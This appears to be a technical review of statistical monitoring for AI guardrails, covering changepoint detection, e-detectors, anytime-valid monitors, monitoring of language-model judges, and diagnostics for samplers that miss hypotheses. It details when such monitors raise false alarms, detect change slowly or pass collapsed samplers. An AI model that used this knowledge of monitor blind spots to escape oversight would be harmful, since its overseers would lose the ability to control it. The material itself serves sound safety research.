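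Some newer methods use signals other than the likelihood of the original image. Kim and Yoon's own method adds more noise to an image the less it resembles stored training examples, as judged by a separate pretrained network, and then uses the likelihood as before. It works about as well when the model is given only the noise, which suggests that detection depends mostly on the comparison with stored examples. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) instead computes the random noise that would have generated a given image, and tests whether it looks like the noise the model assumes. This is the same reversal as in Covington and Miller's uniform parametrization check, applied here to single images.

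### Surprise as a guide to learning

Wang and colleagues designed *mutual information surprise* for automated laboratories and other systems that choose their own experiments. Mutual information, $I(x;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid x)$, measures how much knowing an input $x$, such as a valve setting, reduces uncertainty about the output $y$. The new measure is the change in its estimated value when $m$ observations join the first $n$:

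$$\text{MIS} = \hat I_{n+m} - \hat I_n$$

They derive limits within which this change should stay with probability at least $1-\rho$ if the true mutual information is constant:

$$\log\frac{n+m}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{\sqrt{2m\log(2/\rho)}\,\log(n+m)}{n+m}$$

A value below the lower limit suggests that learning has stalled, and one above the upper limit suggests a sudden gain. The derivation fails for $m=1$, so the method needs at least two new observations. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from one observation whether it is informative or an error.

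One test of the measure used a simple rule, in which the output is the last digit of the input. The measure stayed within its limits during ordinary exploration, fell below them when random digits replaced the outputs, and rose above them when a new region produced new outputs. It also fell below them when the system observed the same point 100 times, although the rule had not changed, so the choice of experiments alone can cause an alarm. Conversely, a process can change and still count as normal, because the definition requires only that its mutual information stay constant. For example, if the pressure rose by 10 bar at every valve setting, the setting would predict the pressure as well as before, though mixing old and new readings might still disturb the estimate of mutual information.

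Wang and colleagues also compared ways of using surprise to steer data collection, in a simulation where ten mobile sensors mapped changing air pollution. The basic method spreads its measurements out until one is surprising, then takes more nearby. The map's average squared error was 6.64 with Shannon surprise and 2.79 with Bayesian surprise. Adding a supervising policy based on mutual information surprise reduced these errors to 1.60 and 0.87. The policy adjusted the sampling and sometimes separated old data from new. Giving the basic method two and a half times as many measurements hardly reduced its error.

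Bayesian surprise may suit this task better because an experimenter wants observations that will change the map. The sampling method also discards a surprising reading if the next ones nearby look ordinary. This rule protects a pollution map from faulty sensors, but in the vessel's record it could discard the 62-bar reading, which is the clearest evidence that the normal model understates the chance of a burst.

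## How can a system keep watching for change without raising endless false alarms?

A guardrail receives observations for as long as it runs, so it has to test its hypotheses repeatedly. But a predictive check with a 5% threshold has a 5% false-alarm rate only if it runs once. A system that repeats the check after every observation, and raises an alarm the first time a hypothesis fails, will almost surely raise one eventually, even if the true hypothesis is on its list.

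If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and used new data, the chance of at least one false alarm would pass 50% after 14 tests and 99% after 90. But each test uses the whole record, so neighbouring tests nearly agree and the chance grows more slowly. For measurements from a bell curve, it is about 19% by the tenth test, 37% by the hundredth and 53% by the thousandth. It still approaches 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, points out. Each time the record grows a hundredfold, the old data hardly affect the average, so the test has an almost fresh 5% chance of a false alarm.

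A significance test repeated at each new observation will eventually raise a false alarm, even if nothing has changed. This is a practical problem for the usual 5% test, which needs a result only two standard deviations out. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied systems in which one language model scores the answers of another AI product. Repeating the 5% test at each new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed, and in 67% on a second data set. Stricter thresholds take much longer to cross by chance. The statistician I. J. Good, quoted in *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014), considered the objection "theoretical rather than practical" because anyone who wanted to be reasonably sure of a result three standard deviations out would have to sample for billions of years.

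### Bayesian changepoint detection

One alternative is to include change in the model. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, divide a record into runs, each with its own unknown parameter, such as an alert rate. The *run length* $r_t$ is the number of observations since the last change. The *hazard rate* $H$ is the prior probability that the current run ends at a given step. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all when an observation $x_t$ arrives:

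1. For each run length $r$, compute $\pi_r$, the probability of $x_t$ predicted from the observations in that run alone.
2. Compute the *growth* probability, that the run continues: $P(r_t=r+1,\,x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1}=r,\,x_{1:t-1})\,\pi_r\,(1-H)$.
3. Compute the *reset* probability, that a new run starts with the next observation: $P(r_t=0,\,x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1}=r,\,x_{1:t-1})\,\pi_r\,H$.
4. Divide all of these by their sum.

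Suppose each run at the chemical plant has a rate of 1, 2 or 3 alerts a day, equally probable at the start, and the hazard rate is 1%. After a long run, the rate is practically certain to be 1. The probability that this run continues is 99%, and the probability that a new run starts with the next observation is 1%. The next day there are four alerts. The probability of that is 1.5% under the old run and 9.1% under the new one, which averages over all three rates. After growth, the old run has 0.99 × 0.0153 × 0.99 = 0.0150 and the new one has 0.01 × 0.091 × 0.99 = 0.0009. The reset, in which another run starts the following day, gets 0.00016. Dividing each number by their sum gives the first row below, and two more days with four alerts give the other rows.

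| Four-alert days so far | Old run continues | New run has begun | New run begins tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4% | 5.6% | 1% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 36.7% | 1% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 84.4% | 1% |

The list of run lengths grows by one with every observation, so Adams and MacKay suggest dropping those with negligible probability. They tried the method on share prices, coal-mine explosions and measurements from a drilled well. In the well data, the estimated run length fell to zero when the average changed abruptly.

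The algorithm assumes that observations within a run are independent and identically distributed, that each run's parameter is drawn independently, and that one family of distributions describes all the runs. These assumptions make it vulnerable to outliers. Predictions are narrow for a settled run and broad for a new one, so an outlier favours the new run. At the plant, a single day with nine alerts raises the probability of a change from 1% to about 90%, even if the cause is a logging error.

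In satellite images of Myanmar, a cloud that slips through the filters can look like a cleared forest and set off a false alarm. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adding an outlier state with its own fixed distribution, which the process can enter for one observation and then leave. The algorithm removes a likely outlier from the run's statistics. The paper also describes an earlier robust version that reduces the influence of improbable observations on the posterior but takes more computation.

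Robustness to outliers delays detection. Suppose 1% of days at the plant are outliers, on which every count from 0 to 20 is equally likely. One day with nine alerts now raises the probability of a change to only 3%, and it takes three such days in a row to raise the probability above 50%. If the rate really has jumped, the guardrail detects the change two days later than before.

Changepoint detection also cannot find an explanation outside its family of distributions. If the rate jumps from 1 alert a day to 9, and 9 is outside the family, the algorithm will report a change, settle on "3 a day" and then stop reporting changes, because each further day with nine alerts fits the current run better than a new one. If the rate was 9 from the first day, there is no change to report.

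### An alarm for "none of these fits"

A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 makes it possible to test after every observation without accumulating false alarms. Let $W_t$ be a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected next value no greater than its current value, whatever has happened so far. *Ville's inequality* states that

$$P\big(W_t \ge 1/a \ \text{ for some } t\big) \;\le\; a$$

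A gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 dollars. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $1/a$ dollars, where $a = 0.05$ in this example, and let $p$ be the probability of reaching that amount. The gambler's average final holding is at least $p/a$, but fair games cannot raise the average above 1, so $p$ is at most $a$.

The guardrail bound uses this inequality to keep the true hypothesis in the credible set. It can also supply an alarm for when the true hypothesis is missing. Take a flexible *reference predictor* $Q$, meaning any rule that gives probabilities for the next observation based on the earlier ones, and compare it with each hypothesis $i$ on the data $D_t$ so far:

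$$E_i(t) = \frac{Q(D_t)}{P_i(D_t)}$$

If hypothesis $i$ is true, the expected factor by which $E_i$ changes at the next observation $y$ is

$$\sum_y P_i(y \mid D_t)\,\frac{Q(y \mid D_t)}{P_i(y \mid D_t)} \;\le\; \sum_y Q(y \mid D_t) = 1$$

so Ville's inequality applies to $E_i$. The system raises the alarm when *every* ratio is at least $1/a$. If the true hypothesis is on the list, a false alarm requires its ratio to reach $1/a$ too, and the probability that this ever happens is at most $a$.

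This guarantee covers the system's whole lifetime. It doesn't require independent observations or a correction for the number of hypotheses, and it holds however small the true hypothesis's prior is. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes the general form, universal inference, which divides the likelihood of a mixture by the highest likelihood among the hypotheses under test.

For example, suppose the hypotheses are that a coin has a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of heads. The reference predictor gives equal weight to every chance from 0 to 1, so its probability for a particular sequence with $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is

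$$Q(D) = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

| Data | Ratio against 40% | Ratio against 50% | Ratio against 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 heads in 20 tosses | 10,100 | 263 | 15 |
| 27 heads in 30 tosses | 2 million | 8,500 | 121 |

With $a$ = 5%, every ratio must reach 20 to trigger an alarm. After 20 tosses with 90% heads, the smallest ratio is about 15, so there is no alarm. One more head would raise it to 22 and trigger one. After 30 tosses with 90% heads, the smallest ratio is 121, which would be enough even with $a$ = 1%.

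At the plant, the reference could be "some constant rate between 0 and 20 a day". After one day with nine alerts, the smallest ratio is the one against "3 a day", at 18. After two such days it is about 640, so the alarm goes off on the second day. It does so even if the rate has been 9 a day from the start, in which case changepoint detection would report nothing.

### Detection delay

The *detection delay* is the number of observations between the start of the misfit and the alarm. If the log of the smallest ratio grows by $g$ per observation on average, the delay is roughly

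$$\frac{\log(1/a)}{g}$$

For a reference that predicts perfectly, $g$ is the relative entropy between the truth and the closest hypothesis. If a coin has a 90% chance of heads and the closest hypothesis is 60%, $g$ is 0.226 nats, and a perfect reference would need about 13 tosses to raise an alarm. The uniform mixture typically needs about 20, because it has to learn the coin's bias first. If the true chance is 65%, $g$ is only 0.005 nats, and the mixture needs roughly a thousand tosses. In an example from *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), evidence accumulates at 0.05 nats per observation, and an alarm with $a$ = 1% takes about 92 observations.

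A stricter false-alarm limit adds relatively little delay, because the delay depends only on the limit's logarithm. Reducing $a$ from 5% to 0.1% makes the delay 2.3 times as long. The size of the misfit matters much more, since halving a small gap between the truth and the closest hypothesis roughly quadruples the delay.

The alarm can sound only if the reference also predicts better than every hypothesis. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* warns that evidence stops accumulating if a process drifts in a direction the alternative does not cover. At the plant, the earlier burst of 0, 0 and 9 alerts would give the constant-rate reference no advantage.

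### Restarting the test

A long uneventful record slows the test. Suppose the coin is fair for 1,000 tosses and then switches to 90% heads. By then the reference has learned to predict 50%, and the frequency of heads in the whole record rises slowly past 60%, which is one of the listed hypotheses. If the observed frequencies match the probabilities exactly, the alarm comes about 560 tosses after the change.

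The *e-detectors* that Shin and colleagues introduced solve this by starting a new test at every observation. In one version, the system adds up the ratios of all the tests, and if every test multiplies its ratio by the same factor $L_n$ at step $n$, the sum follows a simple rule:

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1}+1)$$

The system raises the alarm when $M_n$ reaches a threshold $A$. This makes the *average run length*, the expected time to the first false alarm, at least $A$. Each test has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected sum at the alarm is at most the expected number of tests started, which equals the expected time to the alarm. The sum at the alarm is at least $A$, so the expected time is also at least $A$. For the coin, restarting with an average run length of 1,000 tosses reduces the delay from about 560 tosses to fewer than 40.

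A guarantee on average run length is weaker than a lifetime limit because it allows false alarms to keep coming. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) extends the guarantee to systems that restart after every alarm. If the allowed rate is $\lambda$ false alarms per observation, the $j$-th false alarm comes after at least $j/\lambda$ observations on average. For a guardrail that makes one observation a second, an average run length of 1,000 could mean a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Limiting false alarms to about one a year requires an $A$ of around 30 million, which makes the detection delay about two and a half times as long.

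Shin and colleagues note that restarting can also keep the lifetime limit if the tests' starting weights add up to no more than 1. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. If the test that starts at toss $j$ has weight $1/(j(j+1))$ and the lifetime limit is 5%, detecting the coin's switch to 90% heads takes about 80 tosses after 1,000 fair ones and about 145 after a million.

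For example, they monitored the score differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They didn't specify a distribution, and assumed only that no game's difference exceeded 80 points and that the average before any change was at most −1. The detector, set to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, registered an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

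### Monitors tested in 2026

A test that runs indefinitely will eventually reject any real model over a trivial error. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) avoid this by replacing each predicted probability with a range and raising an alarm only if the environment's actual probabilities fall outside these ranges.

In the running example, a robot moves left or right along a line of cells. The model gives each move a 65% to 85% chance of going as intended, but wind from the left makes the true chance 95% for moves to the right and 55% for moves to the left. For a move to the right, the monitor can bet by multiplying its wealth by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. Even at 85%, the highest chance the model allows, the expected factor is 0.995, so the bet is fair. In the wind, the log of the wealth grows by an average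 of 0.045 per move to the right, so a robot that always moves right triggers an alarm after about 67 steps.

The delay depends on what information the monitor uses. These figures are for a robot that moves left 90% of the time, with the lifetime chance of a false alarm limited to 5%.

| Basis of the bets | Steps before the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true effect of the wind, known in advance | 130 |
| The robot's position before and after each move | 350 |
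| Only how probable the model considered each outcome | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every cell and move | 2,100 |

The monitor that uses only the model's probabilities cannot detect the wind if the robot moves left and right equally often, because the model's errors on left and right moves cancel. This is a sequential version of choosing the wrong discrepancy statistic.

In the 148 test cases where the environment matched the model, all the monitors kept false alarms below 5%. Of the records where a monitor that knew the true dynamics raised an alarm, the new method missed 5.0% when it had no position information. A monitor based on the model's probabilities missed 15.8%, and one with separate estimates missed 21.5%.

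Li used a similar betting method to detect changes in a language model used as a judge. The judge periodically scores a fixed set of answers that people have already rated, so any change in the gap between its scores and the human ratings must come from the judge. The method raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams, below the allowed 10%. On the first data set, the median detection delay was 120 items for a large artificial shift in the scores, 370 for a stricter scoring prompt, and 498 for a model upgrade that made the judge slightly more lenient. A classical detector with a calibrated threshold kept false alarms to 8% but detected the upgrade in only 8% of streams.

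*Conformal test martingales* don't need a list of hypotheses. They give each observation a strangeness score, such as the size of a forecast error, and calculate a p-value by ranking that score among recent ones. If the order of the scores carries no information (*exchangeability*), the p-values are uniform. After each observation, the monitor multiplies its betting wealth by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The bet is fair when the p-values are uniform, and wealth tends to grow when small p-values keep arriving.

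In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used this method to monitor a program that corrects the forecasts of three pretrained models on five real data streams. The monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable scores, but in all 135 runs on the real streams, where a valid 5% limit would allow about seven. Some of these alarms may reflect real changes, since Han and Qu do not assume that the streams were stable. But the monitor also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift, because the self-adjusting program's scores were not exchangeable. E-detectors applied to the p-values from the real streams also raised an alarm in every run.

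These false alarms did harm because each one made the program adapt more aggressively. At one point in the weather data, the program's error was 12 times as high as it was for the same program without the monitor. Han and Qu conclude that none of the methods they considered responds to alarms in a way that limits the harm when an alarm is false.

A guardrail's observations often depend on earlier ones. The "none of these fits" test is safer for such data because each hypothesis predicts the next observation from the whole history, so it can account for the dependence. If every hypothesis gets the dependence wrong, the test may raise an alarm, but that alarm would reflect a real misfit.

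### Harmful actions approved before the alarm

Until the alarm goes off, the guardrail continues to trust its hypotheses. If it approves $m$ dangerous actions per observation, and each has a true probability of harm $h$, the expected number of harmful outcomes before the alarm is roughly

$$m\,h\,\frac{\log(1/a)}{g}$$

At the plant, each increase in the reactor's output has a 20% chance of causing harm, although the guardrail's highest estimate is 0.5%. If the guardrail approves one increase a day and the alarm comes at the end of the second day, the chance of harm by then is 36%. In the robot example, if each step had a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm over the 350 steps before the alarm would be 97%. Even the monitor built with advance knowledge of the wind would need 130 steps, and the chance of harm by then would be 73%. If the chance of harm were one in 10,000 per step,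 it would be only 3.4% over the 350 steps.

Accepting more false alarms has limited benefit, since a fourfold increase in $a$, from 5% to 20%, shortens the delay by slightly less than half. Approving fewer actions between observations reduces $m$ directly. A guardrail that waits for the result of each action exposes people to far less risk than one that approves a thousand in parallel before checking the data.

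The speed of detection $g$ need not depend on the harm $h$. Suppose an action is equally dangerous whether the coin's true chance of heads is 90% or 65%. With one approval per toss, the guardrail would approve the action about 20 times before the alarm at 90% and roughly a thousand times at 65%.

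## How can one tell that the sampler has missed hypotheses it should have found?

The "none of these fits" alarm is guaranteed to stay within its false-alarm limit only if it tests every hypothesis with a positive prior, including the true one. When there are too many hypotheses to test them all, a guardrail can test only those its sampler draws. If the sampler has missed the true hypothesis, the alarm may go off even though the prior includes that hypothesis, or it may fail to go off because the sampler has found another hypothesis that fits the data well.

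### What a GFlowNet learns

Many modern samplers are *amortized*, meaning that a neural network does the heavy computation during training and can then produce a posterior for new data almost at once (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025, *Simulation-Based Inference*).

Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, proposed *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, a family of samplers suited to hypotheses made of separate parts, such as causal diagrams. A GFlowNet builds an object one piece at a time, such as one causal link per step. A reward function $R(x)$ gives each finished object $x$ a positive number, and the network learns to draw objects with probability proportional to their reward.

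Da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026), in *Particle GFlowNets*, set out the usual training condition. A *forward policy* $p_F$ gives the probability of each next step. Different orders of steps can lead to the same object, so a *backward policy* $p_B$ gives the probability of each way of taking the object apart. For every complete path $\tau$ that ends in $x$, *trajectory balance* requires

$$Z\,p_F(\tau) = R(x)\,p_B(\tau \mid x)$$

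Here $Z$ is a number that the network learns along with its policy. The probabilities of all the ways of taking $x$ apart add to one, so summing the equation over all paths to $x$ shows that $Z$ times the probability of drawing $x$ equals $R(x)$. Summing this result over all objects gives $Z=\sum_x R(x)$. Training reduces the average squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides of the path equation, over paths generated by an exploratory policy.

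To sample from a posterior, an engineer sets the reward of hypothesis $i$ to its prior times its likelihood, $R(i)=P(i)P_i(D)$. $Z$ is then the marginal likelihood, which Box used for criticism. A very low $Z$ would mean that the hypotheses explain the data badly, so the sampler might seem to provide a misfit alarm without extra work.

But $Z$ can also be low because the sampler has missed the good hypotheses. In the chemical plant example, with 27 alerts and a prior of one in a thousand on the correct rate of 9 a day, the marginal likelihood is about 0.000077. A sampler that has found only the rates 1, 2 and 3 can satisfy the balance condition on every path it has tried with $Z$ = 0.00000022. That is also the correct marginal likelihood if the prior excludes 9 a day. The training loss on the paths tried is zero in both cases too, so neither $Z$ nor the loss can show whether the sampler missed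 that rate or the prior excluded it.

Engineers call this failure *mode collapse*. Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), who built the visualization tool *GFlowState*, give the example of a GFlowNet that moves across a square grid with high rewards near all four corners. The network may find one corner, sample only from there and stop exploring.

### Why a predictive check cannot locate the fault

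A predictive check simulates data from the hypotheses the sampler draws, so it tests the hypotheses and the sampler together. Dax, Heimel and Louppe warn in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) that a failed check could mean either that the inference is inaccurate or that the simulator cannot generate the observed data. At the plant, the p-value is about one in a million whether the prior excludes 9 a day or the sampler has missed it.

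A collapsed sampler can also pass the check. Deistler and colleagues give the example of a ball thrown with a fixed force at an unknown angle. A distance of 13 metres fits either a low or a high angle, but nothing in between. A sampler that returned only low angles would simulate throws of about 13 metres and pass. If only a high throw could hit a power line, a guardrail relying on this sampler would have no hypothesis that predicted the danger. Testing the sampler on held-back throws would not help, because the low angle predicts their distances just as well. Deistler and colleagues note that even a posterior collapsed onto the single best-fitting value might pass perfectly.

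### Importance weights and k-hat

A more direct test compares how often the sampler draws a hypothesis with how often it should. Let $q(i)$ be the probability that the sampler draws hypothesis $i$. The *importance weight* is

$$w_i = \frac{R(i)}{q(i)}$$

If the sampler is correct, every weight equals $Z$. The *effective sample size*, expressed as a fraction of $n$ draws, measures how even the weights are:

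$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to $1/n$ when one draw outweighs all the others together.

The largest weights may be so rare that a sample misses them. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, estimate how heavy the upper tail of the weights is by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest sampled weights (the top 300 of 10,000 draws). They call the fitted shape parameter *k-hat*. If the true value $k$ is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and weighted averages converge quickly. Between 0.5 and 1 the variance is infinite, but in simulations their method, which also smooths the largest weights, still gave useful estimates up to about 0.7. Above that, convergence was impractically slow, so they recommend a warning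 whenever k-hat exceeds 0.7.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, proposed k-hat as a general test of whether an approximate posterior is close to the true one. Its main advantages are that it applies to the actual data set and doesn't require knowing $Z$, because multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the shape of their tail unchanged. They also showed that $k$ marks the point at which the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes relative entropy, becomes infinite between the two distributions.

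There is only weak evidence that a low k-hat means the posterior is accurate. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2020) compared two approximations in a standard analysis of a treatment tried in eight schools. The one with the lower k-hat (0.40 against 0.55) had larger errors, with standard deviations off by a total of 0.25, compared with 0.03 for the other. In a small regression problem, k-hat was only 0.34 for an approximation that ignored a strong correlation between the two unknowns. But after reweighting, the errors were small in both examples. Huggins and colleagues conclude that k-hat reliably shows whether importance weights can repair an approximation, but not whether the approximation is accurate without them.

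When Uzsoy, Thorp and colleagues (2024) estimated the distances of 157 supernovae, they similarly found no apparent relation between K-hat and how far their fast estimates were from those of a slower, more trusted method.

A guardrail that relies on k-hat should therefore reweight its hypotheses before using them. But reweighting can only correct the proportions of hypotheses the sampler has drawn, because a hypothesis it never draws has no weight to adjust.

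### An effective sample size of 0.99 with 87% missing

Suppose the sampler at the plant draws the rates 1, 2 and 3 in exactly the right proportions but never draws 9. Each weight is then 0.00000022, so the effective sample size is exactly 1, even though the sampler has missed 99.7% of the posterior.

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, shows the same failure on a larger scale. The target distribution consists of eight well-separated bell-shaped clusters in 16 dimensions. A sampler that reproduces one cluster exactly misses 87% of the probability, but its effective sample size was between 0.98 and 1.00 in repeated runs. Trained neural networks that found two of the eight clusters had effective sample sizes between 0.91 and 0.97 while missing 78% to 87% of the probability.

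Xu proves that this also happens with large samples. If the logarithm of the sampler's probability is within $\delta$ of the correct value throughout the region it covers, the effective sample size is at least $e^{-4\delta}$ times the number of samples drawn. With $\delta$ = 0.05, that is 82% of the samples, however much probability lies outside the region. K-hat has the same weakness, because nearly equal weights have no heavy tail.

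Dax and colleagues nevertheless consider a high effective sample size one of the strongest diagnostics available. They accept that it can still fail in one way, when the sampler misses a region, but argue that this is unlikely with their training method. Their networks learn from simulated pairs of hypotheses and data, and training penalises them for giving a low probability to the hypothesis that produced the data. A network that still missed such hypotheses would probably be inaccurate everywhere, so its effective sample size would be low.

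This defence depends on the training method. The networks in Xu's example trained on their own draws, so the loss did not penalise them for ignoring a cluster. A GFlowNet is closer to that case, because its exploratory policy may be able to reach every hypothesis, but a region it never visits during training has no effect on the loss.

### What the sampler's own normaliser measures

The average importance weight is the usual estimate of $Z$, which is also called the *normaliser*. Suppose the sampler can draw only the hypotheses in a set $S$. The expected weight is

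$$\sum_{i\in S} q(i)\,\frac{R(i)}{q(i)} = \sum_{i\in S} R(i) = Z\,(1-M_{\text{supp}})$$

where $M_{\text{supp}}$ is the posterior probability of everything outside $S$. The average weight thus estimates only the part of $Z$ that the sampler covers. If someone knows the true $Z$ from another source, the shortfall gives the missing share. At the plant, $0.00000022/0.000077$ is 0.3%, so 99.7% is missing.

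The comparison fails when the sampler reaches every region but visits them in the wrong proportions. The average weight then equals $Z$ whatever those proportions are. Xu therefore defines *missing mass* more broadly. Divide the distribution into *basins*, each surrounding one peak, and let $p_j$ be the true probability of basin $j$ and $q_j$ the share of the sampler's draws that land there. The missing mass adds up the shortfalls:

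$$M = \sum_j \max(p_j-q_j,\,0)$$

The probability the sampler misses is the probability of basins it never enters plus the shortfall in basins it enters too rarely. Xu built samplers with known amounts of each fault, including the three below.

| Fault in the sampler | True missing mass | Effective sample size | Missing mass according to the normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some basins never entered | 0.104 | 1.00 | 0.104 |
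| All basins entered, wrong proportions | 0.637 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Both faults | 0.162 | 0.94 | 0.104 |

The effective sample size responds to wrong proportions, and the normaliser responds to lost basins. Both faults occur in trained networks. Two versions of one sampler, trained on the same target, had missing masses of 0.57 and 0.56, but the first had found only one of the 32 basins and the second had found all of them. Their set-ups differed only in how training limited large gradients, though Xu did not test whether this setting was generally the cause.

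Using both diagnostics requires an independent estimate of $Z$, which takes a lot of computation, and the probability of each draw, which some samplers cannot provide. The two networks just described produced only draws, so neither diagnostic was available.

### Searching for what the sampler missed

Xu's alternative rests on the observation that detecting a missed basin takes only one point inside it and an estimate of its size, whereas correcting the sampler means retraining it. The check has three steps:

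1. Start many searches from widely scattered points and let each climb to a peak, using the gradient and then the curvature of the target.
2. Estimate the probability of each basin from the height and curvature of its peak, as if it were a bell curve. Divide by the total to get the shares $p_j$.
3. Assign the sampler's draws to the nearest peak to get the shares $q_j$, and add up the shortfalls.

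Treating every basin as a bell curve is crude, but an error that multiplies all the basins by the same factor cancels in the shares. Xu compared the check with *sequential Monte Carlo*, which estimates $Z$ by gradually moving a population of points from an easy distribution to the target. Compute is given as a fraction of the compute used to train the sampler, and errors are average errors in the missing mass.

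| Target | Xu's check: cost | Error | Sequential Monte Carlo: cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clusters | 2.7% | 0.0183 | 70.5% | 0.0154 |
| Eight clusters, larger search | 10.4% | 0.0001 | 70.5% | 0.0154 |
| 32 basins | 2.7% | 0.0014 | 281.7% | 0.0080 |
| 32 basins, stretched and rotated | 2.7% | 0.0008 | 281.7% | 0.1108 |

These targets have 16 dimensions. At 128 dimensions, the check took 19% of the training time, and Xu estimates that at around 700 dimensions it would take as long as the training.

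The check is less useful for small amounts of missing mass. When nothing is missing, random errors in the shares can only increase the sum of shortfalls, so a perfect sampler for the eight clusters appeared to miss 0.098 with the smaller search and 0.006 with the larger one. A guardrail that follows the cautious rule may need a hypothesis with a posterior of 1% or less, and the total $M$ would barely change if that hypothesis were missing. Looking at the individual peaks that the search found and the sampler never visited is better.

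### When to distrust the search

The search can miss basins too, and the estimate of the missing mass can then be too high or too low. If two basins each hold half the probability and both the sampler and the search find only the first, the estimated missing mass is zero when the true value is 0.5.

Xu compares the full search with one a quarter of its size. The check *clears* an estimate if the extra searches raise the total probability found and the number of peaks by less than 10% each, and if peaks reached by only one search hold less than 5% of the total. Xu tried this on 60 configurations (three targets, four search sizes and five random seeds). The check cleared 16 estimates, 15 of which were within 0.01 of the true value. Many of the 44 it did not clear were also accurate, so the check is conservative. The thresholds are rules of thumb that Xu did not calibrate on other problems.

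A sampler that has been cleared may still have missed a basin that is hard to reach, and that basin can hold most of the probability. If each search has a probability $a$ of ending in the basin, $R$ independent searches all miss it with probability $(1-a)^R$. When $a$ is one in a thousand, this probability is still 36% after 1,024 searches.

This happened in a physical test case, a cluster of 13 atoms with about 1,500 stable arrangements. The formula for a basin's size breaks down there because shifting or rotating the whole cluster leaves its energy unchanged, which makes the curvature zero in six directions, but chemists have a standard correction. The search was a more serious problem. It worked at low temperatures, where a single arrangement held all the probability and there was nothing else to miss. At high temperatures several arrangements shared the probability, and 500 searches captured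 only 3% to 4% of what 6,000 searches found. At intermediate temperatures the captured share averaged 63% but varied too much from run to run to be usable. The most probable arrangements at high temperatures were broad, shallow basins that the searches rarely entered, although Xu had expected the most probable arrangements to be easy to find.

### Why no number of queries can certify the result

Xu proves that this limitation applies to every method that only queries the target at chosen points. Suppose an algorithm has evaluated the target and its derivatives at $N$ points, to some finite precision. A narrow bell-shaped bump can be added far from all of them that holds 99% of the total probability, but whose tails fall off so fast that none of the evaluations change at that precision. The algorithm gives the same answer with and without the bump, although the missing mass may be zero in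 one case and at least 99% in the other. Such methods can therefore never prove that no mass is missing, although they can prove that some is.

The theorem assumes no other knowledge of the target, but a Bayesian also knows the prior, and when the data are counts or categories, no likelihood exceeds 1. Unexamined hypotheses can therefore add at most their total prior probability to $Z$. This bound is guaranteed but seldom useful. At the plant, the rates 1, 2 and 3 hold 99.9% of the prior, yet the remaining 0.1% could add as much as 0.001 to $Z$, which is thousands of times the 0.00000022 already found. The bound would guarantee that less than 1% of the posterior was missing only if the unexamined hypotheses had a combined prior below about two in a billion.

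### Discrete hypotheses

Causal diagrams and computer programs have no gradient to climb and no curvature to measure, so Xu excludes samplers of discrete objects from the check. But the sizes are easier to obtain in the discrete case, because the contribution of a single hypothesis to $Z$ is exactly its prior times its likelihood. Suppose the sampler covers hypotheses with a total reward of $Z_S$, and someone finds another hypothesis $x$ outside that set. The missing share of the posterior is then at least

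$$\frac{R(x)}{Z_S+R(x)}$$

For the plant, finding "9 a day" by any method would prove that at least 99.7% of the probability was missing. The bound is weak if the missing probability is spread over millions of individually improbable hypotheses.

A hypothesis is "outside that set" if it is too unlikely to be drawn in practice. The networks in a GFlowNet normally give every possible step some positive probability, so the sampler could in principle draw any hypothesis. But if a hypothesis has a one-in-a-billion chance of being drawn, a million draws will almost certainly miss it, and the effective sample size and average weight will look the same as if it were impossible to draw.

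A cautious guardrail could use such a discovery without retraining the sampler. It can add $x$ to its list, rank the hypotheses again and take the highest harm estimate in the credible set. Membership of that set depends only on the ratios between rewards, because $Z$ cancels. If the guardrail computes each reward directly instead of counting draws, the result also doesn't depend on the sampler drawing hypotheses in the right proportions.

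Engineers can look for missed hypotheses with *independent restarts*, training several samplers from different starting points and pooling what they find. They can then apply Xu's growth test to the pool, since the test needs only a list of hypotheses and their rewards. If each run has a 1% chance of finding a particular hypothesis, ten runs will all miss it 90% of the time, and reducing that figure to 5% takes about 300 runs. Runs that share a design may also tend to overlook the same hypotheses, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that nothing was missed than these figures imply.

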